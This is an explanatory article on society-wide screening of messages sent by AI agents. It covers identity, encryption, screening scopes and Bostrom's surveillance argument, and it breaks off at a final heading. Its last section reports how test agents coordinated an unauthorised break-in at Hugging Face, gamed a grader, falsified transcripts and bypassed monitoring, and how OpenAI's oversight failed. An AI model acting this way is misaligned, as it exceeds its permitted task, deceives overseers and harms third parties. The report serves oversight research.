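# Society-wide screening of AI-mediated communications

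## What it means to screen AI-mediated communications

Society-wide screening of AI-mediated communications means automatically checking the messages that AI systems write, send, receive or relay throughout a society, to flag, delay or block dangerous ones. Its proponents are concerned that in a world with many capable AI systems, several might act together and do harm before anyone noticed. Companies already monitor some of the AI systems they run for abuse. Wider proposals would extend these checks to other companies' systems, to systems that individuals run privately and, in the broadest versions, to the messages people send one another.

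### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, services or other agents, with little human direction. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to reach complex goals. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A language model that can book a holiday or send email for its user has more agency than a program that labels pictures. Anyone who writes a rule for "agents" therefore has to decide how much agency a system must have to count as one.

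Most current agents consist of a language model and ordinary software that supplies it with memory, instructions and connections to outside services. One model can run as thousands of agents at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls each running copy an agent instance, with its own user, history and set of tools. Two instances of the same model may need different treatment, since one may work for a hospital and the other for a fraudster. An agent can also start sub-agents to do parts of its job, so the number of senders can grow during a task.

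The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs estate agents, company officers and anyone else who acts for another person or organisation. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that, under this law, a human agent consents to act for the principal's benefit and under the principal's control. Software does not consent, so something outside the AI agent has to link it to its principal, such as an account, a contract or a signed credential. The literature calls the company that operates the agent the deployer, and this company is often not the principal. When a shopkeeper rents an agent from an AI company to answer suppliers' emails, the shopkeeper is the principal and the AI company is the deployer.

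### Four kinds of traffic

"AI-mediated communication" originally referred to people writing to people. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) quotes the usual definition, from 2020, in which a computational agent works on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". This definition is too narrow for screening, because agents also write to machines. In the wider sense, the term covers any message that an AI system writes, sends, receives or relays, whether the other party is a person or a machine.

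Agent-to-tool traffic runs between an agent and an outside program or service, such as a database, a payment system or a flight-booking site. The messages are mostly short structured requests and the replies to them. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data sources.

In agent-to-agent traffic, one agent hands a task to another, negotiates with it or reports a result. The two agents may serve the same principal or principals who are strangers to each other. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for agents to find one another and exchange tasks.

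Agent-to-person traffic includes emails, chats and phone calls in which a machine holds one end of the conversation, sometimes without the person's knowledge.

The remaining kind is communication between people through an AI, which drafts, rewords or passes on what one person wants to tell another. Some cases are hard to classify. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) draws on interviews with 26 people who ask an AI how to handle a delicate conversation and then write the message themselves. Their messages contain no AI-written text, but their exchanges with the AI may describe the whole situation. The study of dissenting minorities includes the reverse case, in which an AI paraphrased a group member's objection and posted it under its own name.

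Web traffic statistics give only a rough idea of how much communication is AI-mediated. In June 2026 bots made 57.4 percent of requests for web pages, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026), which used data from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. But most kinds of bot are not agents. Shrivastava (2026), in *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, distinguishes agents, which carry out tasks of several steps, from crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and fetchers, which look something up when a user asks a chatbot a question. Agents are the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). The counts also leave out anything that isn't a web-page request, such as messages between agents inside one company.

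### Logging, screening and blocking

Logging means keeping a record of messages or actions that someone can examine later. Screening means automatically examining messages to flag, delay or block some of them. Blocking means refusing to let a message or action through. It can result from screening, but it can also happen without it. For example, a firm can forbid its agents to contact any address outside an approved list without examining the content of their messages.

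Screening is also distinct from logging. A company may record everything its agents do and open the files only after an accident, or it may screen communications and keep no record. The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues compares a messaging app's moderation filter, which deletes a harmful message immediately, with a chat log, which preserves messages for later study. By then, some cloud companies were selling access to language models with live monitoring for abuse but no lasting log. Google's version kept records for 72 hours.

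Screens and logs also catch different things. A screen can act before the harm is done, but only on what a program can recognise at that moment, such as a breached spending limit, a forbidden tool or a leak of confidential data. A log helps to detect harm that becomes visible later. If an agent hires staff for a company and favours one group of applicants, each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the pattern may emerge only after years of hiring. A screen can also delay a message instead of passing or refusing it, as banks do when they suspect fraud and suspend an account until the customer confirms the payment.

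Records of AI agents are in one respect easier to get than records of people. In contrasting AI agents with human ones, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build an AI agent to log its own activity in detail as it works. Developers choose how much the log includes, from an occasional summary to every input and output.

### Containing AI in a society

In computer security, to contain a program usually means to isolate it, for instance on a machine with no network connection. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, call this confinement when the restrictions are part of the AI's own hardware or software. They use containment more broadly, for any measure that limits an AI's effect on the world enough to keep it from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including measures that the rest of society takes outside the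 AI. Suleyman, in an excerpt from *The Coming Wave* (2025), uses the word even more broadly, for a general ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use.

Containment applied to a society leaves AI agents connected, so they can go on buying, writing and negotiating. The controls are in the networks, shops, banks and laboratories through which the agents' actions have to pass. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues offers a useful comparison with road safety, where driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras are part of the road. Screening is like the lights and cameras because it acts on what the model sends and receives without changing the model itself.

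### Five steps, from sender to intervention

Any such system has to identify the sender, capture the message, classify it, review any alarm and intervene. In a hypothetical case, a university biology laboratory uses an AI agent to keep its shelves stocked. The agent compares the inventory with the week's planned experiments and sends a supplier an order for gloves, growth medium and a custom-made DNA fragment.

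**Identify the sender.** The order arrives with an agent identifier, a label that ties it to this particular agent and to the laboratory as its principal. Because anyone can type a label, a strong identifier is backed by cryptography. It may also come with an attestation, a signed statement from hardware or a trusted issuer about what software is running or who stands behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential that would suit this case, which names the human principal, the task, the tools the agent may use, the destinations to which it may send data, a budget and an expiry date. The credential combines two functions that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates: identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, and delegation, which limits the authority that passes to the agent. If the agent hands the price comparison to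 a sub-agent, cryptography can ensure that the sub-agent receives no wider permissions than its parent had. The identifier need not make the laboratory manager's name public. It can work like a car's number plate, which lets an authorised official look up the owner without displaying a name.

**Capturing the message** requires somebody to hold a readable copy of the order, at least for an instant. The university could route all its agents' messages through a gateway, a server that can check, record or refuse them. The AI company that runs the model, or the supplier, could make the copy instead. The AI company has access to everything that enters and leaves the agent, including the instructions that led to the order, while the supplier sees only the order and not what the agent bought elsewhere.

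**Classify it.** A program now labels the order harmless or suspect. Some tests are simple: whether the supplier is on the approved list, whether the total is within budget, whether the DNA matches a controlled sequence. It is much harder to recognise orders that are harmless individually but dangerous together, when several agents have placed them with several suppliers. A monitor would have to combine information about many agents, using their identifiers to work out which had dealt with one another. Some dangers also involve no hostile intent, so a program that searched messages for it would miss them. For example, researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, imagine agents that jointly run an experiment on dangerous pathogens and fail to coordinate on safety standards, so that a pathogen escapes.

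Suppose the program flags the DNA fragment because it resembles a controlled one. A reviewer opens the order, checks the credential, reads any available log and calls the laboratory manager, who explains that the fragment is a routine control sample. The number of false alarms like this that a reviewer must check for each real danger depends on the classifier's error rates and on how rare dangerous orders are.

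**Intervene.** The reviewer can release the order, hold it for more information or refuse it. In a more serious case, the operator can revoke the agent's credential, shut the agent down and inform the authorities. The operator may also have to find and stop the agent's sub-agents. The options narrow with time, and once the supplier has shipped the parcel, only a recall is left.

An error at one step of screening affects the steps that follow. For example, the program can't classify a communication without a readable copy of it, and the reviewer will telephone the wrong laboratory if the order carries a stolen credential.

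### Encryption and metadata

Whether anyone can get a readable copy of a message depends largely on encryption, which converts text into a form that only someone with the right key can make readable again.

Encryption in transit protects a message as it travels from one machine to the next. An ordinary email is encrypted between the sender's laptop and the email provider, whose server decrypts it, stores it and encrypts it again before sending it on. The provider can therefore read the text, but an eavesdropper on a café's wireless network can't. Popular email services and ordinary website connections work this way by default. A gateway is compatible with this kind of encryption because its operator runs one of the machines that decrypt the message, and can read it there without breaking the encryption.

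With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the receiver can read a message, and the service that carries it cannot. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards that expired without becoming a standard, also requires that the receiver can detect any alteration, that each side can verify the other's identity, and that a stolen key does not unlock earlier messages. An "end" may be a person, a device or several devices of one user. If one end is an agent, the company that runs it can ordinarily read the text, because the model needs readable text as input, though the carrying service still cannot. If both ends are people's own phones, a screening program can see the content only on those phones. Checking a message there before it is encrypted is called client-side scanning.

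Metadata are the facts about a message other than its content, such as its sender, receiver, time, size and network address. End-to-end encryption leaves much of this exposed, since servers need some of it to deliver messages. Knodel notes that metadata are often as sensitive as content and difficult to hide completely. From metadata, an observer can work out when two parties first made contact and how often they have been in touch since. In the laboratory case, somebody who could not read the orders might still learn that the agent wrote to four suppliers within ten minutes, and that three agents elsewhere wrote to the same four that day.

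### Four scopes

Proposals differ above all in whose messages they cover. From narrow to wide, there are four scopes.

| Scope | Traffic covered | In the laboratory case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One company's own agents | Messages to and from the agents that a single organisation uses | The university checks the orders of its own agents |
| 2. All agents of registered providers | Messages of every agent that runs on the service of a provider known to the authorities | The AI companies check orders from every laboratory they serve |
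| 3. All agent traffic | The same, plus agents that people run privately | Checks also reach an order from an agent on somebody's home computer |
| 4. All human traffic too | The same, plus messages that people write to one another, with or without AI | Checks also reach the email in which a student orders the item by hand |

Under scope 1, the organisation controls the accounts, the network and often the machines. NIST's planned project stays at this level because, according to Booth and colleagues, control and visibility are greater inside an enterprise. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. Screening between organisations is harder, partly because companies may adopt incompatible protocols.

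Scope 2 relies on deployers, who can already see the inputs and outputs of the agents they run. It misses agents that bypass these deployers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), and a user can assemble an agent from several companies' systems so that no single company sees the whole.

Scope 3 needs other observation points to reach those agents. Companies that rent out computing power could look for unusually large deployments. Tool providers could also set conditions for access. Chan's summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* for general readers gives the example of a bank that requires a digital signature unique to each agent.

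Scope 4 is less separate from the other scopes than it looks in the table, because agents' traffic already contains much human speech. When a customer answers an agent's email, the reply falls under scope 1, 2 or 3, depending on who runs the agent. A single letter can also fall under two scopes. If a woman asks a registered provider's agent to draft a letter to her brother, scope 2 covers the drafting session, but if she then copies the text into an encrypted phone app and sends it herself, only scope 4 covers what her brother receives.

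## Proposals for screening and the argument behind them

The case for screening the messages of every agent in a society, or of every person, depends on five premises:

1. Capable AI will spread to many actors.
2. Some of those actors, or some AI systems themselves, will attempt catastrophic harm.
3. Such an attempt needs communication.
4. Somebody can observe that communication in time to stop the attempt.
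5. No less intrusive measure would be enough.

The conclusion depends on all five. The second and fifth come largely from a philosophical debate about dangerous inventions of any kind, which began before today's AI agents existed.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

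His main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. In the alternative history, a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass are enough. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but among billions some would, out of hatred, for ransom, under a delusion or just to see what happened. Different people acting separately might destroy hundreds of cities.

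Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, in which states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking even laws that almost everyone supports. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other. And people's motives vary so widely that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but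 he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Reducing the number of people willing to devastate civilisation lowers the risk by a smaller proportion. Nobody knows how many such people it would take with a future technology, and Bostrom treats each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) as about equally likely. Suppose one person in a million is willing, or about 8,000 people worldwide. Halving the group to 4,000 then cuts the risk by only about 8 percent, because the remaining 4,000 are still enough in scenarios that require only a few people or a few hundred. Bostrom's rough estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

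He therefore turns to preventive policing, the ability to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his sketch of an extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them. The authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would show whatever people typed or read. This surveillance goes beyond scope 4, the widest of the four scopes, because it covers everything people do, not only their messages.

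Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. That is about $1.1 trillion a year for 7.7 billion people. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what such a system would cost to build and staff. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, even without counting any catastrophe it prevented. That saving depends on function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified building it.

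### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

The paper concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour without settling the matter. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he declines to judge the overall balance. Around the time the paper appeared, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported on a talk he had given about it under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, but quoted him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

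In the summary for policymakers of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that could devastate civilization would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios it would have to be in place before the invention exists. A blogger might explain how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. He considers building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, but acknowledges that even this could make tyranny more likely.

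He suggests starting with much narrower measures: better tracking of dangerous biological materials and equipment, monitoring of scientists in certain laboratories, stricter identity checks on customers of biotechnology suppliers, and more background checks on staff. None of these requires access to the general public's messages.

Surveillance of individuals would also not address some of the dangers in the paper. It suits cases where small groups can easily cause destruction. Where powerful states have an incentive to strike first, better domestic surveillance might not help and could make matters worse, so Bostrom proposes global governance instead. He puts a race to build superintelligent machines in the same category as these conflicts between states. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to a rival who accepts greater risks,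 and screening private messages would not remove that pressure.

### Applying the argument to AI agents

The evidence that capable AI is spreading is fairly good. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, capabilities now available only through a company's monitored service will be available on private hardware within about a year.

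Access to a capable model isn't the same as access to a weapon, however. In the alternative nuclear history, every household has the ingredients. When an attack requires scarce materials or specialised equipment, many people may know how to carry it out, but only a few may be able to get what they need. The spread of AI also weakens the screens that are easiest to build, because scope 2 covers less as more people run agents privately. Anyone who argues for screening because of open-weight models is therefore arguing for at least scope 3.

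As evidence that some people would attempt a catastrophe, Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Few people have had both the intent and the skill to cause a catastrophe, but AI could increase their number. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse, and users can consistently get around the safeguards.

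In the AI version of the argument, the attackers may also be AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it falls far short of showing that a system would attempt a catastrophe. Agents may also do harm that nobody intended. Chan and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on visibility that groups of agents could create harmful feedback loops, as high-frequency trading programs have done. Monitoring might catch these loops too.

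The premise that attacks need communication is more plausible for what AI agents do to the outside world than for how they or their users plan it. In Bostrom's nuclear example, hundreds of people each destroy a city, and he stresses that they need not coordinate, so a screen that looked for conspiracies would find none. A lone attacker who relies on a company's AI model has to send it messages, which may leave text on a server, but planning with an open-weight model at home leaves no such text. The plan may then become visible only when the agent acts, because an agent can do little in the world without sending a request to a tool, a shop or a bank. Chan and colleagues rely on this in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* when they argue that restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do.

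It is also difficult to observe the communication in time. Bostrom says that success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether the authorities can distinguish them from permitted behaviour. He thinks it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could prevent a considerable share of attacks by individuals, but this is a judgement, not a test result. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues expect real-time monitoring to work best when a flagged action clearly breaks a rule and the reviewer can quickly decide what to do. A plan made up of ordinary purchases over several months might meet neither condition.

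Some evidence suggests that monitoring can work on a single provider's service. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it detected and blocked a September 2025 attempt to use its Claude models to automate cyberattacks. An unknown number of other attempts may have gone unnoticed, and the Consensus warns that adversaries can get around most methods of monitoring AI use across a society.

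The accuracy a screen needs in telling plotters from innocent people also depends on how frightened the public is. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, there would probably be strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government would find such a policy much harder to defend before a disaster like that.

### Whether anything less would do

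Bostrom considers several alternatives to surveillance and finds each too weak to be a general defence. Secrecy fails once other researchers make the same discovery. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already widely available, and punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction.

But Bostrom is looking for protection against any black ball, including those nobody has imagined. Against a known danger, narrower measures may be enough. Vaccines and protective masks could limit the harm from an attack with an engineered virus even if nobody had read the attacker's messages. Bostrom could answer that a virus which masks can stop is not a black ball, since it does not devastate civilisation by default. That answer protects the argument, but it makes surveillance necessary partly by definition, and nobody has yet shown that any real technology, with or without AI,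 fits the definition.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He treats the two hypotheses as regions of a continuum and does not defend the friendly one. He used to assume it, and thinks many technology enthusiasts still do without argument, but he now takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously.

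Neither view is easy to test, because the dispute is about all possible future technologies. Nielsen asks the reader to imagine a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would think it impossible until they understood enough chemistry to start a fire that consumed everything. Humans may be ignorant of something similar. He also observes that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire does less damage where there are firefighters and fire-resistant materials, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. On this view, a society can make some inventions less dangerous by preparing for them, without watching everyone who might misuse them.

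Nielsen finds it far from clear that the benefits of Bostrom's surveillance would outweigh its harms. He suspects there are other solutions, though he does not specify them. He still asks whether surveillance could be designed to enhance liberty. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would guarantee freedoms at least as good as today's while detecting and suppressing catastrophic risks. The guarantees would be mathematical where possible and rest on strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers this as an alternative to proving that AI systems are safe, which he thinks would help only if well-meaning people built the most powerful ones.

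He is optimistic partly because most surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight, so there should be easy improvements to make. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know about people. He does not present them as models, and the comparison is of limited use for judging a system that could send police to someone's door. No design for provably beneficial surveillance exists yet.

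A universal screen could also weaken other defences. A government that expected to intercept every attack would have less reason to pay for vaccines or strengthen hospitals and power grids, and an attack that got through would then do more damage. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that surveillance would leave other defences unchanged.

### Proposals that stop at agents

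Of these authors, only Bostrom describes a system that watches everyone, and he does not recommend it. The proposals written specifically for AI agents are more limited. They call for identifying agents, monitoring what they do and keeping records, and they do not extend to messages between people.

| Proposal | What it involves | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom tag, a hypothetical case in Bostrom | Continuous video and sound from every person | Wider than 4 |
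| Provably beneficial surveillance, from Nielsen | Detection of catastrophic risks with guaranteed liberties | Not specified |
| Visibility measures, from Chan and colleagues | Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs | 2, with possible extensions to 3 |
| Agent infrastructure, from Chan and colleagues | Identifiers, separate channels for agents and means of intervention | 1 to 3, depending on adoption |
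| Singapore Consensus, from Bengio and colleagues | Traceable identity for agents and research on wider monitoring | 1 and 2, with research towards 3 |

The 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues is aimed at deployers. A bank could use an identifier to learn that it is dealing with an agent and whether the agent has met certain security standards. Regulators could count these identifiers to measure how much agents do in different parts of the economy. Real-time monitoring might flag any payment above a set amount for the user to review. Logs could include an agent's memory and reasoning, which would help an investigator find out why a long task went wrong.

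Chan and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to apply these measures only in high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or to record that an agent used a tool without recording what it sent. They also warn that if important services admitted only agents from approved deployers, users might have to rely on agents that did not serve their interests.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate routes by which agents reach a digital service. If malicious instructions began to spread from one agent to another like a computer worm, a travel site could close its agent channel and continue to serve people. Such channels would give scope 3 a technical boundary, so that a service could monitor its agent traffic without monitoring its human customers. The boundary would fail if agents used the pages designed for people. As agents get better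 at using those pages, they need a special channel less, so Chan and colleagues think it may be urgent to encourage its use. A service could attract agents to the channel by allowing them more requests per minute there than on its ordinary pages.

The same paper proposes oversight layers, which combine a monitor that detects when an agent's action needs attention with a way for a person or a trusted program to intervene. A company can benefit from an oversight layer even if nobody else has one, whereas an agent identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. This may favour starting with scope 1, at least for organisations with little money, although the paper takes no position on which measures should come first.

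Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Each agent would have an identifier and non-transferable credentials that expire. They divide the work among several companies. For example, the agent's developer would build the system that issues credentials, and the cloud platform would tie each credential to a trusted computing environment so that a thief could not use it elsewhere.

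The Consensus also calls for research on monitoring groups of agents to detect and shut down coordinated misuse. That is close to the purpose of society-wide screening, but the Consensus describes itself as a set of research priorities, not a policy. Most tools for monitoring agents as they run still work inside individual systems, and the standards that might connect them are only emerging.

Even these proposals would cover some private human speech. Bengio and colleagues want AI providers to monitor use of their services for people who may be at risk of psychological harm or who intend to cause it. To do so, a provider would have to examine what users told its chatbot about their own distress, although it would not read messages between people.

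## What AI agents did when they found ways to communicate

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to break in or to work together. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the agents to test how well its models could break into software, and had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

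The case is documented in unusual detail. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from messages the agents sent and from transcripts that record each agent's actions and written reasoning step by step. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

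### From one note to a joint attack

Two months earlier, during training, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many of the sandboxes had no access to the internet or to other agents, but they did have access to a shared internal service from which agents could install software. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, according to OpenAI's technical report. By May 26 some agents had also found a way through the service to the internet, partly by using information from these notes.

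In late June agents gained administrator rights over the service, and on July 4 their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which erased the board as a side effect. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had started a new board by a different method. Most of them ran on an internal research model that was trained while the old board existed, and deleting the messages did not change what the model had learned.

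Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. That request started the board that carried most of the later traffic. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the internet and posted them for the others. Early the next morning the same agent got private data out of one of Hugging Face's servers. A second agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began to run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded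 four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12 for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority found the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined the attack.

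### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board.

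Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check transcripts to see whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so these flags would have received full marks. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which says that a flag counts only if the agent used that flaw, and they thought the grader would check their transcripts. The agents therefore spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

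Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

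Agents also adopted goals from one another. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent paused because attacking Hugging Face went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

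Some agents refused to take part. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). However, in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

Nobody asked these agents to cooperate, but OpenAI had trained the model behind most of them to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks, agents can divide up work through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI thinks the agents carried this habit over to channels it had not approved. Its later review found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became more common during one training run. The incident is good evidence that agents can carry cooperation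 from one setting into another, but much weaker evidence that agents without such training would band together.

### How the agents divided the work

One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Agents specialised in different parts of the attack, claimed jobs so that others would not duplicate them, and posted vetoes or requests to wait. Some looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to try experiments that could ruin their own test results but might produce information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

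The agents also needed a way to tell who had sent a message. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day. These signatures prove that two messages came from the same sender but, unlike the agent identifiers in screening proposals, do not link the sender to a principal. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

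Coordination often broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Other agents overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. By July 13 the group had not found a general way to cheat the grader. The investigators could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents expected the grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them, and partly succeeded. An agent could make its transcript show one command while a different one ran, or show output the command had not produced. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7 percent, contain such entries. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the same transcripts. The true number is probably somewhat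 higher, because the automated search missed several known cases and might have missed subtler forgeries. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier entries, apparently without success. Their reasoning contained many plans to deceive the automated grader but only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the report by Wijk and colleagues, because the transcripts with false entries came from OpenAI. The two reports may describe different records. Neither settles the question, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs. In either case, a log is weaker evidence when the agent can tamper with the software that sends data to it.

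### Four warnings

OpenAI owned the models, the sandboxes and the service that carried the messages. This was scope 1, a company watching its own agents, where screening should be easiest. Even so, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the board and the decision to shut down the tests.

In late May, when the message board was about two weeks old, an internal team saw an agent using it and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders of the July response did not know about the board, so the team either misjudged the importance of what it had seen or had no effective way to pass it on.

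On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the test. This was mainly a failure of judgement. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator rights the day before, but they knew that agents were communicating and probing the network, neither of which the test required.

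The response on July 5 suffered from both problems. After the outage, staff found unauthorised accounts and software on the service. They closed the security holes they knew of, rebuilt the service and told its developer about the flaw. Colleagues had held information about the board for eight days, but the leaders of the response did not have it. The leaders did know that agents under test had taken control of an internal server, but they treated this as a security flaw to fix and allowed testing to resume two days later.

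On July 19, an alarm about unusual credential use led staff to begin stopping the tests within six hours. Their judgement was sound, but the alarm came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected their investigations only on July 20, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

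OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents described their actions openly, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, after using its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. An earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they did not do on June 27. OpenAI now expects staff who respond to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

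### How much the outside inquiry could establish

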